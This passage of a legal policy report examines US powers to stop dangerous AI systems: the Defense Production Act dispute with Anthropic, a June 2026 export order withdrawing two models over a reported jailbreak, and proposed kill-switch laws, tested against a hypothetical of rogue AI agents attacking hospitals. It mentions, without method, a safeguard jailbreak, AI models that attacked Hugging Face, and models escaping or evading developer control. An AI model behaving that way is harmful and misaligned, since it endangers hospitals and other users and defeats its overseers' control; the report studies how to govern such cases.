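Anthropic refused, and the administration apparently dropped the idea of using the Act. That Friday, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said Anthropic would keep serving the military during a six-month transition. Lawfare reported that the company vowed to challenge any such designation in court. Within a week, the government had gone from threatening to force Anthropic to supply its model to refusing to buy it. Rozenshtein had pointed out that it was hard to call a company a security risk while claiming that the country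 could not do without its product.

Because no order was issued, no court had to decide whether one would have been lawful. Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have made. The first was for the same model without the contractual restrictions. The government could have argued that this was an existing product on new terms, and Anthropic could have replied that the restrictions were part of the product and that it sold no unrestricted version to anyone. Charlie Bullock, who surveyed federal powers over AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

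The other possible demand was for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions. This looks much more like ordering a new product and would raise free speech questions if courts treat training decisions as editorial choices. Rozenshtein compares it to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those requests. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural statute that grants no specific power to compel production, so the government would have had a stronger case under the Defense Production Act.

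The threat could have worked without any of these questions reaching a judge. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim criticised it the next day. Warren said Congress had not passed the Act to give officials "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). In an emergency, too, officials who can plausibly threaten a company with a power this broad may get what they want without giving reasons that a court could examine.

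### The April 2026 energy determinations

On 20 April 2026 Trump signed five determinations under section 303 of Title III. Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* lists their subjects: coal and baseload power, large-scale energy infrastructure, grid equipment, petroleum, and natural gas.

Data centres stand to benefit because they need so much electricity, but the Federal Register texts barely mention AI. The *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) on large-scale energy infrastructure mentions neither AI nor data centres, and neither does the text on grid equipment. The coal determination does give AI's demand for energy as one reason to keep coal plants running.

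These determinations let the government spend money but do not require companies to do anything, as the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* points out. The money comes from $1 billion that Congress set aside in 2025. By October the Energy Department had earmarked up to $425 million for 13 coal plants and up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

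The determinations also show how a declared emergency weakens the Act's checks. Normally, section 303 spending of more than $50 million on one industrial shortfall needs an act of Congress. Trump waived that requirement by citing the energy emergency declared in January 2025. Roll Call found that Republicans in competitive races appeared with officials at several of the funding announcements that autumn.

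### Can the Act make a company stop?

The statute grants no express power to shut anything down, but the regulations come close to granting one. *Types of allocation orders*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), describes a "directive" that can require a person to "refrain from taking certain actions". It can stop production of an item, prohibit the use of selected facilities, or divert facilities to another purpose. Read literally, the regulation would let the Commerce Department forbid a data centre to use a particular room of servers for a given tenant.

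Officials and scholars disagree about how far Title I goes. Rozenshtein reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security read it broadly and think the government can make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, reads it more narrowly and argues that if Congress had wanted such a power, it should have written it clearly. Baker also found that the government has barely used allocation since the Korean War. This dispute is about orders to supply something, so applying it to an order to stop requires further argument.

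On a broad reading of the Act, the president could set a condition that nobody may use this data centre's computers to run these agents. National defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, the president may allocate services on any conditions that seem necessary, and the regulations list prohibition as an example.

On a narrow reading, allocation means sharing out something in short supply. For example, the government restricted civilian use of aluminium in the 1950s because the armed forces needed it. An order to switch off an AI agent because it is dangerous does not free up anything the armed forces or hospitals need. The Energy Department's allocation rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.217.50 Policy*, fits this reading. Under the rule, officials are to distribute allocation orders equitably among suppliers and not make anyone give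 up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order closing one company's site would do nearly the opposite.

The Act also sets a scarcity condition for controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce and essential, and that the government could not otherwise meet defence needs without causing appreciable hardship. Government lawyers could argue that the condition does not apply to an order to a single data centre, because such an order does not control distribution across a market. That may be right, but the condition suggests that Congress was thinking about shortages rather than dangerous machines.

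The narrow reading seems stronger for an order whose only purpose is to stop an AI system. The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against emergency tariffs makes judges more likely to require clear language from Congress, and the Act has none about shutdowns. The president would have a much better case if the emergency response needed the computers. For example, investigators might need substantial computing power to analyse the attack, and officials could order the operator to divert the affected servers to that work, which would also take them away from the agents. But if the servers then sat idle, a court would probably conclude that the order's real purpose was a shutdown.

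An order to supply computing capacity is the easiest of these to defend, since cloud companies already sell it and the priority power exists to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. The government would have to pay, and under the regulations a company can normally refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. An order to build something new, such as a tool to disable the agents, would be harder to enforce because companies may, by default, reject orders for items they do not supply.

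### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has reauthorised it at least 53 times since 1950, and it lapsed as recently as October and November 2025. Trump signed the latest extension in early September 2026 as part of a stopgap spending law. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the extension moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. If an AI emergency began during a lapse, the president would have no Title I powers and could not use Title VII to demand information. A few provisions would remain in force, including the one on voluntary agreements.

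The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026. It would extend the DPA to 2031, and the House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April. In June its sponsor, Warren Davidson, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

The bill does little about AI directly. It would create a subcommittee on emerging technology to study how AI and other technologies affect national defense, with no power to give orders. Some of its general changes would matter more:

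- The president could use Title I's priority powers only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.
- The maximum fine for withholding information would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
- The president could not use information collected under the Act to obtain sensitive personal information.

The first change would be only a small obstacle in the test incident, because a president can declare a national emergency within hours. It would do more to prevent a repeat of the Anthropic dispute, in which the government wanted different contract terms and had no comparable crisis to cite. The limit on personal information could hinder officials if they needed to identify who was using an account.

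### The test incident under the Act

Suppose again that the data centre, its tenant and the model's developer are all American. Title VII gives officials their best chance of finding out what is running. They could demand records from all three companies at once and justify the demand as part of protecting critical infrastructure. A company could object that the demand had too little to do with administering the Act. The current fine would matter little to a large developer, but refusing to help while hospitals were failing would harm it in other ways.

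The Act is also good at bringing in help. Officials could place priority orders with security firms, with the developer for its engineers' time, and with cloud companies for clean servers where hospitals could restore their records. They could not use Title I to conscript individual engineers, because it excludes employment contracts. A voluntary agreement could let rival AI laboratories pool what they knew about the agents. FEMA made such agreements with medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic so that they could coordinate and share information.

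To isolate the agents, the Commerce Department could issue a directive prohibiting the operator from running the tenant's machines. Its legal basis would be doubtful, but it might stay in force long enough to be useful. Bullock expects a company facing an order under the Act would comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days, but by then the agents might have been offline for most of a week. The same delay would apply to an unjustified order, so a government acting in bad faith could seriously damage a company before a judge intervened.

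Closing the whole site would be harder to justify, because the Act is meant to secure essential supplies and a closure would cut off computing capacity that hospitals and banks need.

In variant A, where the system runs abroad, the Act gives the president little power over a foreign operator. IEEPA, the sanctions statute, suits that case better. The Act could still help defend American hospitals. Its definition of national defense includes critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, so officials could also prioritize equipment for an ally under attack.

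In variant B, copies of an open-weight model run on many private machines, and there is no supplier whose production the government could halt. Officials could still use priority orders to move hospitals and payment companies to the front of the queue for security staff, software fixes and replacement equipment while the copies kept running.

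## United States: the June 2026 order that withdrew two Anthropic models

The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. But on 12 June 2026, less than four months after the threat, the Commerce Department went much further and used export controls to bar foreigners from two of the company's AI models. Within hours, nobody could use either model. Export controls require no emergency, and they normally govern what American companies may send abroad, such as advanced chips.

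### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5, a more restricted model with strong hacking abilities, and it had safeguards meant to stop people from using those abilities for attacks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

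Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The two sides disagree about what happened next. The White House adviser David Sacks said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*). A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Politico reported that Amodei argued in several calls that the jailbreak was narrow, so the company probably knew of the concern before the order, though it may not have known how seriously officials took it.

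The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that "until further notice" it needed "an individually-validated license" to export either model to any destination or any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer and left its older models running.

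Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the withdrawal as the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. American customers lost access along with foreign ones. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. More than 80 cyber security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the Commerce Department to lift the restrictions.

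Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for approved organisations and for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline until Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day. Lutnick credited "significant progress" and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and future releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) said it was unclear how the company had dealt with the original concerns.

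### How using a chatbot became an export

Commerce relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Exporters usually check the bureau's published list of controlled items, but AI models were not on it in June 2026. A Biden-era rule had added model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

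The bureau can control an unlisted item quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation, and the government does not normally publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters typically concerned particular buyers, whereas Lutnick's covered every foreigner.

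Lutnick cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The order's stated reason was this risk of diversion. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that finding some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to base a worldwide ban on a provision about specific countries.

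The order applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The rule makes sense for a blueprint, since an engineer who has seen it can take the knowledge home. It is much less clear what a company releases when the technology is an AI model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that Commerce might try to control.

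| What Commerce controls | Who loses access | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Foreign employees who handle the weights; anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Few, since weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous outputs | Foreign users who ask for certain information | Officials must identify the controlled items that the outputs help people develop or use |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce has long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

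Lutnick's order restricted any use of the running models, a position that is the hardest to defend. The bureau had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover such access.

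Commerce's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a rival can copy the model's abilities this way, access starts to look like a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that computers run, from the deemed export rule, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is also a much better reason to limit mass querying than to cut off a hospital that asks ordinary questions.

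A foreign person, for these purposes, is broadly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, and mistakes could bring criminal penalties, so the safe course was to disconnect everyone, which took the models off the domestic market too. The order is therefore a strange precedent for a shutdown power, because its effect at home depended on a gap in Anthropic's records. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If companies adopt such controls, the same order would leave a model running for Americans.

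### What notice, reasons and review Anthropic got

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. According to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, Lutnick cited the provisions and the diversion risk, but not Amazon's findings or cyber security. The company therefore had to work out from meetings what would satisfy the government.

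Six days after the order, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, what would end the restriction and who would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 before it treated the models as an emerging technology. A well-designed emergency power would have required officials to answer these questions in the order itself.

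Companies have fewer grounds for challenging export control orders in court than for challenging most federal agencies' decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets people ask a court to set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most actions under it from that review. A company therefore cannot use the usual route to argue that Commerce misread the evidence or overreacted. It can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or goes beyond what Congress authorised, but courts accept the second argument only when the agency has clearly overstepped. The technical dispute about whether access is an export matters so much partly because it is one of the few arguments left.

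Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made that argument in a lawsuit filed in Washington on 23 June. The company asked the court to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It also argued that the model's output counts as informational material, which Congress exempted from IEEPA. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to stop and illustrates how an order like this can do all its damage and expire before any court rules on it.

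The order also had no expiry date. When Lutnick loosened the restrictions on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the licence terms if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time".

### The case for acting fast and in secret

Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. If that was right, every hour of public access gave attackers an opportunity, and a public rulemaking would have taken far too long. Publishing details of the jailbreak could also have taught others to use it. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used it, although it was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it. Senior officials told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5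 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and exist to govern civilian products with military uses, such as frontier models.

Anthropic disputed the facts. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that a demonstration had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company also said that no model resists every jailbreak, so applying this standard across the industry would halt new releases. Commerce has not published the evidence that would resolve the dispute.

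Even if the government's account is right, it justifies less secrecy than Commerce used. Officials had good reason to hide a working jailbreak from the public, but Anthropic had already seen a demonstration, so giving the company a written finding and a clear test for lifting the order would have revealed little. Urgency also explains the secrecy of the first weekend better than that of the following two weeks. Rozenshtein points out that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and so risked locking out some of the researchers who could fix the problem.

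The lack of published criteria also made it hard to rule out a bad motive. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Sacks denied any connection, and an official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. That may be a good reason to single out one company, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how officials measured that level.

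### A voluntary framework backed by a threat

Ten days before the withdrawal order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. Officials use classified tests to decide which models it covers. A participating company can then give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before sharing it with trusted partners, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. General release usually follows the partner stage, so the total delay may be longer than the government's review. Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

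On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models and released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news" and that the company said such a process should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

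Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies find it hard to refuse a request once the government has shown what it can do to one that resists. Some on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary preapproval regime, which its author had predicted when Trump signed the order.

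The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before launch and relies on early access.

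Conner's description of the process as "licensing" seems accurate for the most capable models. An administration official told Axios that any future model above Mythos's level would need to go through the government before release. The case against the word is that the executive order cites no statutory power to require permits, and that OpenAI waited only about two weeks. Just Security also expects courts would quickly block a mandatory scheme with no plausible basis in statute. But a court can do so only if a company sues, and a leading laboratory has strong commercial reasons to accept a short delay instead.

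An ordinary licensing law would at least set out criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the current approach "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Conner worries about favouritism, since officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a company's product while a competitor launched. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that another administration might have acted against Mythos. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* likewise accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but objects to a process that outsiders cannot judge.

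### The test incident under export control law

A review of emergency statutes alone would miss the fastest power that American officials have used against a commercial AI model. The Commerce Department needed no emergency declaration or vote, and Anthropic withdrew the models the same evening. But Anthropic hosted the models, could switch them off and chose to obey, whereas the operator in the test incident cannot stop the agents.

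Under export control law, officials can demand records from companies subject to the Act, which would help if a foreign customer had rented the servers or the developer had sent the model abroad. They would have a much weaker basis for asking an American tenant what it was running for its own use in an American building.

Whether Commerce could isolate the agents depends on where their model runs. If the developer hosts it, an "is informed" letter might lead the developer to withdraw the model for everyone within hours, as in June. That would stop the agents, but also every other service built on the model, possibly including tools that the hospitals were using to recover. If the tenant runs its own copy, the letter would probably have no effect, because an American company that uses a model in the United States with American staff exports nothing. The July attack on Hugging Face shows the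 same weakness. OpenAI was testing the models itself, and a rule about foreigners' access would not have required its American staff to stop.

Commerce has no obvious way to use these rules to close the data centre, because a licence requirement controls who may receive technology and the agents already have it.

Export controls work better in Variant A, where the system runs abroad. If the foreign machines depend on a model hosted by an American company, Commerce could order that company to cut off the particular customer rather than the whole world. The order would still rest on the contested theory that access is an export, but the company would have little reason to challenge it to keep a customer whose agents were attacking hospitals. If the foreign operator has its own copy of the weights, Commerce can only restrict future supplies, such as replacement chips, and the agents could keep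 running for months without them.

In variant B, the open-weight case, the regulations might not apply, because they exempt software that its owner has already made widely available, which may include published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help at the right chokepoints, but an order to the developer after publication comes too late.

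## United States: proposals in California and Congress for an emergency stop

The Commerce Department's June order used rules about foreigners to make two AI models unavailable to everyone. In November 2026, California's governor and three members of Congress proposed more direct laws that would let officials stop an AI model because it is dangerous. None of these proposals is in force. For now, California's strongest emergency power over AI companies is a 1970 statute that governors mostly use for fires, floods and earthquakes.

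### California's second attempt

In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to build "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training, in the words of the summary on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The bill gave officials no power to order an immediate shutdown, although the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

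Newsom then convened a group of experts, and their June 2025 report led to a much milder law, SB 53. Staff of the California Assembly called its approach "very light-touch". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a system for reporting critical safety incidents. Developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. The law has no shutdown requirement. An earlier version would have made developers disclose information about their ability to shut a model down, but according to the California Assembly's analysis, it would not have required them to keep that ability.

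The recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November 2026 would require AI companies to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, included only the requirement for companies. Britain's amendment NC12 also combines preparation with a power to give orders, but it puts the duties on data centre operators rather than AI companies.

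Verification matters because a shutdown protocol that nobody outside the company has tested may fail when officials need it. California has started to build the means for such checks with two recently signed laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors.

The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model being able to design its own successor without human input. This would be more a standing limit on research than an emergency stop. A company could easily avoid the definition by having an employee approve each design and arguing that a human was involved. A usable cap would need a measure of how much of the work the AI did.

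Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has pledged to move quickly on legislation. But an ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Two-thirds of each house would have to pass it as an urgency measure for it to take effect immediately.

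### The bills in Congress

Representatives Don Beyer (Democrat), Sara Jacobs (Democrat) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. Jacobs said it also contained a targeted emergency power to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

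A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) groups it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Schiff's bill would require approval before each release, which Hashim and colleagues see as formalising what the Trump administration already does.

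Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The House sent it to committee on July 23, and it was still there in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pushed to add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

A fourth bill deals with emergencies most directly. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had carried out that attack. It would require a kill switch in the most powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model. A company that ignored an order could face a penalty of $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

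| | California's recommendations | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Lieu and Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency involving a dangerous model | "Serious and immediate danger" | July text defines "imminent catastrophic risk" | Certain emergencies, including a loss of control |
| Who decides | The state; no office named in the announcement | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Department of Homeland Security |
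| What officials may order | Immediate shutdown | Stopping the model | Blocking the model | Shutdown or a lesser limit |

The announcements from California and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors give no time limit for an order and describe no route of appeal, although the sponsors promise "due process". Any federal bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

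### What an official would have to decide

If hospitals were failing and an official had an hour to act, the official would first have to decide whether this was a "serious and immediate danger." The phrase is easy to understand, but two officials could apply it very differently. One might stop a model that had escaped its test environment but had not yet harmed anyone, while the other might wait until someone died. Waiting could be disastrous, but an official who acts too early could cut off a service that millions of people use and then lose in court.

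The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk more exactly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. Because the definition covers foreseeable harm, the official would not have to wait for 50 casualties. The payments half of the test incident fits the definition less well, because shops that cannot take cards for a week lose sales, and it is doubtful whether lost sales count as property damage.

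The same text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present for years before any harm occurs, so the definition, read literally, covers any model already capable of causing a catastrophe, even if no catastrophe is close. A court would probably require that the harm be near, but an official responding to an emergency would not have time to ask one. A definition based on how soon the harm is likely to occur would be safer.

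A power to block a release may also be useless against a model that is already running. LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) presented California's plan as a way to halt releases, and Schiff's licensing system would apply before release. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face had never been released, so blocking its release would have had no effect. An emergency power therefore needs to cover internal testing. The FRONTIER Act's July text is promising because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's own use and storage of a model.

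An order to switch off "the model" could mean switching off one customer's account, one version, or every copy the developer hosts. Lieu and Moran's bill allows an order that only limits a model, so officials could start with less than a full shutdown. A power that allows only full shutdown would repeat the main problem of the June order.

Lawmakers could limit how long an emergency order lasts and let companies appeal it without slowing the first response. For example, an order could lapse after a week unless a judge extended it, and the company could get a hearing within days while the model stayed off. A short expiry would also make a hesitant official more willing to act on incomplete evidence, because a mistaken order would do less harm.

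### What a governor can already do

California's Emergency Services Act lets the governor proclaim a state of emergency when people and property in the state face disaster or extreme peril too great for any one city or county to handle. The Act's list of causes includes cyberterrorism. The actions of an AI agent with no political aim may not count as cyberterrorism, but the list also covers "other conditions", so the governor would not have to decide whether they do.

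After a proclamation, the governor can exercise all of the state's police power (its general authority to protect health and safety) within the affected area. The governor's orders have the force of law, and breaking one is a misdemeanour punishable by up to six months in jail. In *Gallagher v. Newsom* (2021), a state appeals court held that these powers include making new rules, much as a legislature would. The governor can also commandeer private property if the state pays its reasonable value. In this respect, the governor has more power over a data centre than the Defense Production Act gives the president.

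On paper, California's governor could already order a data centre in the state to disconnect a tenant, so the November recommendations would add less legal authority than their headline suggests. They would add preparation, since the 1970 Act does not require AI companies to build a shutdown procedure or to let anyone test it. They would also reduce legal doubt, because no court has decided whether a governor may use a general emergencies law to switch off a commercial AI service.

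The Act's checks are fairly weak. The governor must end the emergency as soon as possible, and the legislature can end it by a resolution without the governor's signature, but the emergency does not expire automatically. California's COVID-19 emergency lasted from March 2020 to February 2023. Other states have become stricter. In 2021, Pennsylvania voters limited their governor's disaster declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

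State legislatures can do most of their useful work before a crisis. Some may not be in session when one begins. The Texas legislature normally meets for only 140 days every two years. California's sits for most of the year but usually has to publish a bill for 72 hours before voting on it, which is a long time if hospitals have lost access to their records. It can waive the wait if the governor says a declared emergency requires this and two-thirds of the house considering the bill agrees.

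Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts on AI, states have a political opening, and even a moral duty, to protect their citizens. That is a good reason for a state to prepare, but how far its orders can reach depends on federal law and the Constitution.

### Conflicts with federal law

Congress can override state law, and several 2026 drafts would have done so. Roll Call (2026) described a June bill that would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment. The bill would probably have blocked California's cap on self-improvement, because the cap regulates development. An order to stop a model that was attacking hospitals would have been more likely to survive. Required shutdown protocols would have been hard to classify, since a company builds them during development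 and uses them afterwards.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A single national authority would spare companies contradictory orders, but if it hesitated or misjudged the danger, no state could act in its place. Another proposal is the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it harmful on balance.

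By contrast, none of the three new bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would displace stronger state laws, and Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". State and federal orders could still conflict. If the Pentagon had placed a priority order for a model under the Defense Production Act and California ordered the same model shut down, the federal order would probably prevail. A workable law would require state and federal officials to notify each other before they act, or immediately afterwards if there is no time.

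Even where Congress has not acted, courts can strike down state laws under the Constitution for placing an excessive burden on interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. That ruling helps a state defend a ban on a dangerous model in its own market. It would be much less help if California ordered a San Francisco company to switch off servers in Texas that serve customers in Ohio, because the order would directly control conduct outside the state. In December 2025, an executive order by President Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, including on interstate commerce grounds.

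### The test incident under the proposals

Place the data centre in Santa Clara, with an American tenant and an American developer, and assume that the proposals are law.

The duty to report would fall mainly on the developer. The FRONTIER Act's July text counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, without SB 53's condition that someone be hurt. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) gives a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. But a developer that has licensed its model to the tenant may not know that anything is wrong. The tenant and the data centre operator have the best information, and under the Emergency Services Act the governor could order both to answer questions. Federal privacy law generally stops cloud companies from giving customer records to a government without legal process, but they may volunteer them if they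 believe in good faith that someone could die or be seriously hurt.

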